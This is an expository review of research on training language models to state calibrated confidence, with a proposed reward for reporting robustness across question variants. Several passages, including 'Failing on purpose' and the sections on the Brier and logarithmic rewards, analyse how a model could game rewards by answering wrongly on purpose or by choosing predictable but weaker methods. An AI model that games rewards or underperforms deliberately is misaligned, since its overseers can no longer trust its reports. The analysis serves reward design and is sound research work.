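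### Why rewarding only correct answers favours guessing

The standard reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1 by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so guessing is always the better choice. Stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Mehul Damani, who co-led one attempt to fix this, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that standard training gives a model "no incentive to express uncertainty or say I don't know".

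Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with this standard reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The trained model got 63.0% of questions right. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% for every answer would get the same three scores, since it would be wrong 37% of the time and its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On six other datasets, the trained model again scored almost exactly as if it always stated 100%.

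Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, but in their results it did so only outside the training task, where the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, the training task, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model was already nearly certain about everything and became more accurate.

### Correctness minus the Brier score

Their alternative subtracts the Brier score from the reward for a correct answer. If *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, then

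reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

A correct answer earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last expression is largest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its chance of being right. Its average score is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose it is choosing between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance. If it states those chances as its confidence, the first answer scores 0.36 on average and the second 0.09. If it gives the first answer with a confidence of 1, its average score is only 0.20.

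The Brier score alone would be a bad reward because a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. A model that states 0.6 and is right 60% of the time would lose 0.24 on average. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, can be exploited in this way.

A reward that combines correctness with a logarithmic score can still favour deliberately wrong answers, even though the logarithmic score also favours honest confidence. With natural logarithms, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right earns *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) on average. At 60% this is −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

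*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the Brier version's success to its bounded penalty, which never exceeds 1. But the weight on the penalty matters too. If the Brier penalty counted double, an honest model would earn 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer would again earn more. A large enough reward for correctness can always outweigh a bounded penalty. With the logarithmic penalty, however large the reward, a deliberately wrong answer earns more when the chance of success is small enough.

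This derivation shows which report scores highest, but it doesn't show that a model has enough information to estimate *p*, or that training will teach it to.

### How well the reward works

Damani and colleagues had the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither. The classifier in the table is a second language model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The first figure in each cell is for HotpotQA, and the second is the average for the six other datasets.

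| Training | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.07 / 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

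The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. But a model could achieve much of that improvement without varying its confidence from question to question. A model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.235, which would account for roughly 0.135 of the 0.16 fall in the Brier score.

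The AUC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned to distinguish between questions. On HotpotQA, it could do this partly by noticing that a paragraph it needed was missing, which is useful but is weak evidence of what it has grasped. The AUC of 0.68 on the other datasets is better evidence, because the researchers had not removed any paragraphs from those. The calibration error on those datasets was still 0.21, which the researchers acknowledge is high.

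Training on 15,000 maths problems gave a similar result, with a calibration error of 0.10 compared with 0.26 for the correctness-only reward. A separate classifier was equally well calibrated and ranked answers better, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. The trained model matched that AUC when it first learned from 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, but its accuracy on other subjects was then 43.8% instead of 50.9%.

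The reward mattered more than the written analysis. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for correctness reduced its error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

The trained model's confidences can still contradict each other. When it gave several incompatible answers across samples of the same question from another dataset, its confidences in those answers often added up to more than 1. *UCPO* reports that existing rewards for uncertainty can also lead to overconfidence during training and to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the designers intended. To address this, it compares confident responses only with each other, and uncertain responses only with each other.

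### Metacognitive feedback

A model can also learn to report its internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim for this in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their model writes a confidence between 0 and 1 after each sentence of its answer.

To estimate the internal confidence behind a sentence, the researchers sample other responses to the same question. A second model judges whether each response is consistent with the sentence. Suppose that, of 20 responses, 15 are consistent with it, three contradict it and two leave the matter open. Counting the open cases as half, the internal confidence is 1 − (3 + 1) ÷ 20, or 0.80. For each sentence, the model earns

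faithfulness reward = 1 − (stated confidence − internal confidence)²

averaged over the response. Smaller rewards for correctness, ordinary calibration and the right format are added to this, with the faithfulness reward given 12 times the weight of either of the first two.

The model then judges its own faithfulness. It sees its response and gives a number from 0 to 1 for how confident it is that its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The researchers compare this number with the share of sentences where the two really were within 0.10 of each other:

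*Z* = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

Suppose a response has two sentences. The first has a stated confidence of 0.80 and an internal confidence of 0.75, and the second has a stated confidence of 0.90 and an internal confidence of 0.50. Only the first sentence's confidences are within 0.10 of each other, so the actual faithfulness is 0.5. If the model predicted 0.6, *Z* is 0.99, and if it predicted 1, *Z* is 0.75.

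*Z* affects how strongly training reinforces the response. Ordinarily, that strength is the response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Liu and colleagues take the part of the advantage that comes from faithfulness and multiply it by 1 + *Z* if it is above zero; otherwise, they leave it unchanged. Among responses that are more faithful than average, training therefore favours those whose faithfulness the model judged correctly.

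Without the restriction to above-average responses, a model rewarded for predicting its own faithfulness could earn the reward by stating bad confidence figures on purpose and correctly predicting that they were bad.

Finally, another language model can turn the numbers into words. Liu and colleagues collected people's ratings of how much confidence various phrases express and sorted the phrases into bands 0.05 wide. For each sentence, the rewriting model chooses from up to 20 phrases in the matching band and adapts the wording to the requested style. Developers can change the style without repeating the training. Human judges preferred the results to those of an earlier training method at least 95% of the time on naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit to the context.

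### The 63% gain

Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten datasets. Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between stated and internal confidence, weighted so that every level of internal confidence counts equally. The Brier scores below are for internal confidence, so they don't measure how well the stated confidence matches the truth.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness score | Accuracy | Brier score of internal confidence |
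|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The abstract reports a gain of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning. That figure is for Qwen, which scored 0.83, compared with 0.51 after standard training. The gain is large partly because standard training had left Qwen slightly worse than no training. Llama's gain was 9%. The baseline also depends on how the researchers chose the training questions. They had each model rate how well its wording matched its confidence, then kept the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. When they averaged those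 ratings over 20 responses, Qwen scored 0.62 after standard training, which would make the gain about 34%.

The scores look better than they are. If internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that gives one-sentence answers and always states 0.5 will be off by 0.25 on average and score about 0.75. Liu and colleagues say any constant report scores 0.5, but that is true only for a model that always states 0 or always states 1. The prompted frontier models, which expressed their uncertainty in words, scored below 0.75, with GPT-5 at 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.70.

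However, the trained models did more than state a middling number every time. For a version of Llama trained without metacognitive feedback, the researchers broke down the PopQA results by internal confidence. The model scored 0.71 in the lowest tenth of the confidence range and 0.90 in the highest, while always stating 0.5 would score roughly 0.55 in both. The researchers report that metacognitive feedback worked about equally well at every confidence level.

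Faithfully reporting internal confidence helps only if that confidence is informative. With metacognitive feedback, Llama's internal confidence had a Brier score of 0.26 (lower is better). Its accuracy was 0.41, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.41 would have scored 0.24. Llama therefore learned to report a number that, on average, predicted correctness worse than a constant would. Qwen's internal confidence was more informative, scoring 0.19 against about 0.245 for a constant.

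### Does the self-judgement matter?

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the model judging itself. Even a prediction that is off by 0.5 gives a multiplier of 1.75, so the method gives nearly double weight to most responses that are more faithful than average. A fair control would multiply the weight of all these responses by the same constant. The variants that Liu and colleagues compared all keep the self-judgement. In the closest test, doubling the weight on faithfulness for every response lowered Llama's score in an early version of the set-up from 0.65 to 0.57. This is some evidence that extra weight alone doesn't help, but the doubling also strengthened the penalty for below-average responses.

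Small design choices also changed the scores substantially. Replacing the squared error in *Z* with the plain difference lowered Llama's average from 0.84 to 0.77. Raising the difference to the power of three quarters gave 0.62, but the square root gave 0.74, so the score didn't fall steadily as the exponent shrank. Tightening the definition of a faithful sentence from 0.10 to 0.05 gave 0.74. In early experiments without the self-judgement, rewording the system prompt moved Llama's score between 0.63 and 0.72. Each of these effects is at least as large as the 0.07 that metacognitive feedback added for Llama. The researchers used a single random seed, so some of the variation could be chance.

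Liu and colleagues also trained the models on more than PopQA. Before the reinforcement learning, they taught the models the format using 200 questions from each of the ten evaluation datasets, with internal confidence figures attached. Without this stage, Qwen's average was about 0.69 instead of 0.83, so the results overstate how well it generalised from PopQA alone. Llama depended much less on this stage.

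The benefit of letting the model choose its own training questions is also uncertain. When Qwen was trained on randomly chosen questions, its faithfulness was 0.76. The paper gives its accuracy as 0.23 in one table and 0.53 in another, apparently for the same run. If 0.53 is right, letting the model choose made little difference to accuracy.

### Confidence at the end or a warning along the way

A confidence figure that a model states at the end of its response comes too late to prevent an error. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared this figure with a marker that the model can write while reasoning to show that it is uncertain. They trained separate versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for each signal.

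The reward for the model's final stated confidence, *q*, is 2*q* − *q*² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which equals correctness minus the Brier score. Training with this reward lowered the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

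The calibration looks less impressive in a breakdown by dataset. The average confidence in this table follows from the other columns.

| Dataset | Share correct | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| HotpotQA | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
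| TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The model overstated its accuracy by about 16 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and understated it by about 21 points on TriviaQA. Such errors can cancel out when the datasets are pooled. In every dataset, though, the model was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. The correlation between its confidence and its success over repeated attempts at the same question also rose from 0.18 to 0.52.

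The reward for the marker has four values: 5 for a correct answer without the marker, 3.5 for a correct answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Using the marker more than twice costs extra. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, it can expect 7*p* − 2 without the marker and 3.5*p* with it. The marker pays when

3.5*p* > 7*p* − 2, or *p* < 4/7

Under the final reward, the model should use the marker whenever its chance of being right is below about 57%. An earlier version of the reward used values of 5, 1, 0 and −1, which put the threshold at 20%. As expected, the models used the marker more often with the higher threshold. It appeared in 57.5% of responses and flagged 76.0% of errors with the final reward, compared with 40.0% and 61.2% with the earlier one. Readers therefore learn little from a marker unless they know what the developers rewarded.

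Across six factual datasets, the trained model used the marker in 68.9% of responses. Guo and colleagues' table shows that wrong answers with a marker rose from 37.97% to 58.70% of all answers. Their text describes these figures as shares of wrong answers, but dividing by the error rate puts those shares at about 46% before training and 82% after. The trained model also flagged about 36% of its correct answers. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, it flagged around 95% of wrong answers and 85% of right ones, so the marker there mostly indicated that the questions were hard. Accuracy across the six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, partly because the untrained model often failed to write a final answer line.

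Both signals helped the model decide when to search for information. Over 2,500 questions from five datasets, the model searched for 48.1% of questions and answered 41.6% correctly when it used the final confidence figure. With the marker, it searched for 61.4% and answered 40.9% correctly. Searching for every question gave only 28.4% correct answers, because the retrieved text sometimes made answers worse. Training also improved the models' answers, so better decisions about when to search may not explain the whole gain.

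### What changed inside the model

Guo and colleagues then compared the trained models with the original one and found that training on the final confidence figure mainly changed the probabilities of the digits in that figure. Training on the marker also changed the probabilities of the words around the marker.

They also compared how activations were arranged in the original and trained models where each signal appears, using a score that equals 1 when the arrangements match. The score stayed close to 1 in every layer for the confidence figure but fell steadily in the later layers for the marker. Training changed the two models' parameters by broadly similar amounts, so the marker model's activations didn't differ more simply because more of the model had changed.

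The researchers conclude that training on the final figure brings out information about confidence that the model already had, while the marker requires a new internal state. The first conclusion fits earlier evidence that a model's activations can predict its errors better than its stated confidence does. But the activations might also stay nearly unchanged if the model only learned to state a lower typical number. Always stating 0.36 would have achieved about four fifths of the improvement in the Brier score. The rise in the correlation with repeated success is better evidence that the model learned to use information about each question.

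In another test, Guo and colleagues replaced the activations at a single position in the response and measured how much the output changed. Replacing them at random points in the reasoning had more effect than replacing them at the confidence figure, which had almost none. The model seems to assemble its confidence from the whole response, although the researchers treat this result as only suggestive.

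### A scoring game in the prompt

Some of the same feedback can go into the prompt, without changing the model at all. In the method of Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, a model first plays 50 rounds of a game. In each round, it answers a four-option question from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and states a confidence *c* between 0.25 and 0.99. Its score is

30 × log₂(4*c*) if right, and 30 × log₂(4(1 − *c*) ÷ 3) if wrong

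A confidence of 0.90 earns 55 points for a right answer and loses 87 for a wrong one. Raising the confidence to 0.99 increases the gain to only 60 but the loss to 187. Random guessing with a confidence of 0.25 scores zero either way. Confidence can't go below 0.25, so a deliberately wrong answer earns at most zero. This game therefore avoids the problem that Damani and colleagues found with logarithmic rewards.

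The expected score is highest when *c* equals *p*, the chance of being right. This isn't true of a symmetric rule, in which a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, although Fang and colleagues say it is. If the gain at confidence *c* is *f*(*c*), the expected score is (2*p* − 1)*f*(*c*), so a model with a 60% chance of being right should state whatever confidence has the largest gain.

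The prompt for each new question then begins with the history of all 50 rounds, including the model's answers, confidences and scores, and a running assessment of whether the model is overconfident. The prompt ends with "Let's think step by step." Fang and colleagues tested four models on exam questions, trivia and school maths, and separately measured the effects of the history and the instruction to reason.

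| Prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Game history | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

Most of the improvement came from the reasoning instruction, which reduced the calibration error by 0.145 without the game. Accuracy also rose, so an overconfident model would have looked better calibrated even if its confidence had stayed the same. Adding the game history reduced the error by another 0.036 but slightly lowered the AUC. A model can see from the history that it tends to be overconfident, which can help it choose a better typical confidence level. The history contains nothing about the new question, so it isn't surprising that adding it didn't help the model rank its answers.

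### The best report on a memorised answer

These methods reward a model for accurately judging whether its answer is correct, or how often it would give that answer again. They don't reward it for predicting how well it would do on variants of the question, where it may do much worse. In the earlier example, the model always gets Question B right in its original wording but gets its variants right only 45% of the time.

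Suppose the model honestly reported its depth of grasp of B as 0.45. Under correctness minus the Brier score, it would earn 2 × 0.45 − 0.45², or about 0.70, while stating 1 would earn the full reward of 1. The faithfulness reward would give the same two values, because all the samples agree, so the internal confidence is 1. With Guo and colleagues' marker, admitting uncertainty about B would earn 3.5 instead of 5. All three rewards would train the model to report B exactly as it reports A, despite A's higher robustness of 0.90.

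Adding the variants of B to the training questions would not be enough to fix this. The model would learn to report lower confidence on the wordings it gets wrong, but it would still earn the most reward by reporting 1 on the memorised wording. Reporting 0.45 there would earn the most only if the reward depended on how well the model answers the other wordings.

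## Training a model to report its own robustness

A reward that depends on the other wordings is easy to write down. Let *D* be the share of a question's variants that a model answers correctly, and let *d* be the share it reports. The report loses

(*d* − *D*)²

so reporting 0.95 on a question where *D* is 0.45 costs 0.25. No published study seems to have trained a model to report this share for individual questions. The design here is therefore an untested proposal, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

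### Scoring a report of depth

The model reports before it sees the variants, so it can't know *D* exactly. If *m* is the expected value of *D* given what the model does know, the expected loss is

E[(*d* − *D*)²] = Var(*D*) + (*d* − *m*)²

The report affects only the second term, which is zero when *d* equals *m*. A model that thinks *D* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5 should therefore report 0.7.

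For questions A and B from the earlier example, *D* is 0.90 and 0.45.

| Reported for A / for B | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.126 |
| 0.675 / 0.675 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 0.90 / 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting the average for both questions cuts the loss by 60%, so a model in training could get most of the available reward without learning to tell A from B.

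Yin and colleagues ran into the same problem when they simulated users who gave models feedback, some of it wrong. They used several statistical methods to estimate each model's accuracy in each subject from that feedback. For 14 of 18 models, using the average of all the feedback for every subject was more accurate than estimating each subject separately. For GPT-5.5, the average scored 0.800 out of 1, while two of the methods that estimated subjects separately scored about 0.60. Sparse data helps explain this, since each session had only 50 questions across 20 subjects.

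Yin and colleagues therefore also measured the error that remains after removing overall bias. When the models estimated their accuracy without feedback, this error was 0.106 for GPT-5.5 and 0.103 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek underestimated its overall accuracy by 68 points, but it judged the differences between subjects about as well as GPT-5.5 did. A depth report needs both scores, because developers can correct a wrong overall level with a little data but can't add differences the model never reported.

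One way to summarise the result is to compare the report with a baseline:

skill = 1 − (average loss of the report ÷ average loss of the baseline)

If the baseline is 0.675 for everything, the exact report has a skill of 1 and the report of 0.95 for both has a skill of about −1.5. But a constant baseline is easy to beat. Suppose other models average 0.88 on A's variants and 0.50 on B's. Someone who had never used this model could then predict 0.88 and 0.50 and be nearly right. A model's report must also beat this generic baseline to show that the model has learned something about itself. This is difficult, since Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general.

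### What researchers have trained models to predict

In the earliest work, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 in 2022 to state its confidence on arithmetic questions, with its accuracy on each type of question as the target (*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, 2024). This target reflects more than one wording, but it would be the same for A and B if they were of the same type.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, came closer to measuring related knowledge. They took 3,472 people, places and other subjects, with about five questions on each, and trained a probe to predict what share of the questions a model would answer correctly. The probe's only input was the model's activations while processing the subject's name, and training minimised squared error. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68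 with the true shares, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the subject's popularity on Wikipedia, so the activations contained information beyond how famous the subject was. But they counted a fact as known if the model answered at least one version of the question correctly, which hides the sensitivity to wording that *D* should capture. The estimate also came from the probe rather than from the model's own report.

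*Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* (Kim, Jang and Yang, 2025) trains a model to predict how often it will solve a given maths problem. The model tries the problem 16 times and separately predicts its pass rate. The reward for the prediction is 0.01 raised to the power of the absolute error, which can favour a prediction far from the expected pass rate. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that it will always solve a problem and a 40% chance that it never will. Predicting 0.6 earns 0.12 on average, while predicting 1 earns 0.60. A reward based on squared error would favour 0.6, the expected pass rate, which is what a reader would want to know.

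*Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (2025) compares a model's confidence across different formats of a question, and lowers the confidence estimate if the model becomes less confident when the format changes. This could catch some fragile answers, but a model that is equally confident in every format keeps its original estimate even if it answers incorrectly in most of them.

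In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) give the clearest warning about what such training teaches. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct option. On topics left out of training, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with the actual probabilities. Before training, the correlation was only 0.04, but those estimates were stated in words, while the trained ones came from a probe.

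But the trained models had learned two different signals. Their predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they tracked how concentrated the model's probability was on one option, whether or not that option was right. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with concentration and 0.99 with accuracy.

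A report trained on *D* might generalise in the same way. On an unfamiliar topic, it would track how firmly the model held its answer to the original wording. This firmness is high for both A and B, so the report would fail on the cases it was meant to detect. Training with *D* as the target might discourage this, because the target would often be low even when the model held its answer firmly, but nobody has tested this.

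### Failing on purpose

If training rewarded only accurate reports, a model could get a perfect score by answering every variant wrongly and reporting 0, just as it could with the Brier score alone. The obvious repair is to reward *D* as well:

reward = *D* − (*d* − *D*)²

This reward extends Damani and colleagues' reward, correctness minus the Brier score, from one answer to a share of answers. With the best report, the expected reward is *m* − Var(*D*). Because *D* lies between 0 and 1, its variance can't exceed *m*(1 − *m*), so the expected reward is at least *m*². A model with any chance of success therefore expects more than the 0 it would get by failing everything.

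However, this reward can favour the worse of two methods of answering. Suppose the first method gives a *D* of either 1 or 0.2, with equal probability, and the model can't predict which. The average is 0.60 and the variance is 0.16, so the expected reward is 0.44. A second method that always gives a *D* of 0.50 earns 0.50. The model would learn to use the second method, which is less robust on average, because its robustness is easier to predict.

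Giving *D* more weight limits how much average robustness the model can give up for a higher reward. The variance is never more than 0.25, so if *D* counts five times, the limit is 0.05. Another option is to draw one variant at random after the model has reported, and use its result, 1 or 0, in place of *D*. The expected reward is then *m*², so for any one question the method with the better chance of success always has a higher one. In the example, the expected reward is 0.36 for the first method and 0.25 for the second.

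Developers could also reward answers and predictions separately. The pass-rate method rewards attempts at a problem only for correctness and predictions only for accuracy. Training therefore never reinforces an attempt for being predictable, though the same parameters still produce both attempts and predictions. Yax and colleagues went further and trained a copy of each model to predict the accuracy of the original, which stayed fixed, so the copy could not lower the accuracy it was predicting. The copy also lost the ability to answer questions, so developers would need the original for answers and the copy for reports.

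### One target for every wording

The model should give the same depth report for B whichever wording a user chooses. Training can encourage this by calculating *D* once for the whole set of variants and using that value as the target for each one. The target is then 0.45 even for the wording that the model has memorised.

The closest existing example involves guard models, which check a chatbot's replies for harmful content. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found that these models can be very sensitive to phrasing. One gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. To fix this, they had a language model paraphrase each reply and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. They then scored the whole set with the guard model, combined the scores into one target, and trained the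 guard to give every paraphrase that score, all without human labels.

The results depended heavily on how they combined the scores. Using the mean as the target made the guard's verdicts very stable, but apparently by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell slightly. Some models no longer rated any of the test replies as confidently unsafe, which Pinneri and Louizos call robust "in a trivial sense". They got better results with a target that depends on how the scores are distributed. For example, if a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. With this rule, accuracy rose by between one and three percentage points in five of six models and barely changed in the sixth.

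Llama Guard's average flip rate, the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict, fell from 44.5% to 24.7% after training. But the average gives equal weight to three groups of replies. Before training, the rate was 50% for confidently unsafe replies, 83% for ambiguous ones and only 0.25% for confidently safe ones. If most replies were confidently safe, the overall flip rate was already much lower than 44.5% before training.

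A set with a shared target must also contain real paraphrases. On an existing set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs that the filtering model accepted met a high human standard of similarity. The rate is probably higher for deliberate paraphrases, because the writer was trying to keep the meaning. But one published example treats "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in," and a guard that scores those two differently may be correct.

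Like the structure-aware training of Xu and colleagues, this method changes the model's answers rather than its report about them. Its target also comes from the model's own scores, so the whole set can drift in one direction. *D* can't drift this way because it depends on an answer key, and the mean is the right target because the model should report the share itself. But a similar trivial solution exists, since a model that reports 0.675 for every question is perfectly consistent across wordings. Researchers would have to check that the model's reports stay the same within a set of variants and differ between sets.

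### Choosing the variants

Rewordings are the easiest variants to produce, but they may be too easy for strong models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found in one test that a paraphrase turned about 4% of GPT-4.1's right answers wrong, compared with 26% for the small Llama 3 8B. If rewordings were the only variants, GPT-4.1 could report 0.96 for every question and lose very little of its score. The set also needs altered rules, applications and related questions for *D* to differ much between the questions a strong model gets right.

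Mixing rewordings with applications raises another problem, because a single figure doesn't show which kind the model fails on. B's nine successes out of 20 might be eight of ten rewordings and one of ten applications, or four rewordings and five applications. A student preparing for an exam should treat those cases differently. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's success on one prediction task often failed to carry over to another task in the same dataset, which is a reason to expect uneven results. A separate report for each kind of variant would be more useful, and squared error works for each.

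A model may also learn patterns specific to whatever generates the variants. If a program always changes the numbers and never the rule, a model rewarded for *D* gets a lot of practice with new numbers, and its measured robustness will rise even if it still applies the old rule where the rule has changed. The guard study included a test of this kind, using paraphrases in styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Verdicts on confidently unsafe replies became more stable in all six models, but the flip rate for confidently safe replies rose in three of them, in one case from 18.9% to 26.9%. Using several independent sources of variants should make such patterns harder to exploit, but some sources have to be kept out of training to test whether it worked.

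### Keeping up with a changing model

Training can also change the robustness that the model is learning to report, as Blandfort and Pawar found when they fine-tuned models on their own records. Developers could keep the targets up to date by measuring *D* again throughout training. The pass-rate method already compares each prediction with repeated attempts by the current model. At first the model predicted far too high a pass rate, but its predictions fell sharply for about 80 steps and then matched the true rate as that rate rose. Learning to predict didn't hurt performance on six maths benchmarks, where an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 55.7%, compared with 51.2% for the same training without the predictions.

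An internal signal may help a model's report stay accurate as the model changes between measurements. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, their probe's estimates rose for those subjects and tended to fall for others. Developers could still end training by freezing the part of the model that answers and training only the report, so that the last measured *D* remains correct.

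### Answer keys and cost

Every variant needs a correct answer to mark the model's answer against. If the answer key wrongly rejects a tenth of the model's right answers, the measured *D* is 0.81 for A and about 0.41 for B, and the model will learn to report those figures. Errors concentrated in one kind of question are worse, because the model would seem to have a shallow grasp of just those questions. Xu and colleagues had a language model write the related questions for their facts, then put the questions through screening, verification and expert annotation. Doing this for a large training set would be expensive. Checking whether the answers to different variants agree would need no answer key, but a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would get a *D* of 1.

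The number of answers also grows quickly. In their study of confabulation, Kim and colleagues combined 30 paraphrases with four instructions and five ways of sampling an answer, or 600 answers per question if they used every combination. Even 20 variants for each of 10,000 training questions would take 200,000 answers.

Training can use far fewer variants because one random variant per question gives the right target on average, although each target is noisier. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) estimates a model's confidence from repeated samples, sorts it into five bands from "very low" to "very high", and trains the model to write the matching phrase itself. After training, the model can report its confidence without extra sampling.

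Testing needs more variants per question. Suppose *D* averages 0.7 across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2. Even perfect reports of *D* would have a correlation of only about 0.74 with a measurement based on five variants, compared with about 0.91 for one based on 20.

### A test on unfamiliar questions

The best existing design for a test comes from Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* They took three models that answer questions about images and trained each to predict its own accuracy on various kinds of task, such as counting objects, and under conditions such as blur or low resolution. They then tested each model on kinds of task left out of its training.

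Training taught the models how accurate they were overall, but not which tasks were hard for them. Before training, they overestimated their accuracy on these tasks by 13 to 16 points, and afterwards their estimates were within about two points. They learned this from their own results, since models trained on another model's record moved their estimates towards that model's accuracy instead. When asked which of two unfamiliar kinds of task they would do better on, the models were right 48% to 68% of the time. Choosing the kind on which other models had the higher average accuracy was right 94% to 96% of the time. The models' failure to tell the tasks apart is a real case of what the example describes, where a model reports 0.675 for both A and B.

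A second experiment came closer to robustness by training the models to predict how much accuracy they would lose on a smaller or more compressed image. The models then used these predictions to choose the lowest-quality image that would keep the loss within a set limit. On average, their choices were 1.7 quality levels from the best one before training and 1.0 after. Training on a very different model's losses instead reduced the gap to 1.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on information about the model itself. Choices based on the average losses of other models were closer than either, at 0.7.

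A test of depth reports could follow the same plan. Researchers would train a model on rewordings and new numbers, then test it on altered rules and applications in subjects absent from training. Those subjects must be very different from the training subjects, because the arithmetic categories that Yax and colleagues held out were close enough to the training categories to make prediction easy. The test should include only questions that the model gets right in their original wording. Otherwise, a measure of ordinary confidence could score well by separating right answers from wrong ones.

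The report would then compete with several other predictors on the same questions.

| Predictor of *D* | What it means if the report does no better |
|---|---|
| One constant for every question | The model has learned at most its overall level |
| A classifier that sees only the question's text | The wording gives away as much as the report does |
| The average *D* of other models | The report adds nothing to what is hard for models in general |
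| Another model trained on this model's record | There is no sign of privileged access |
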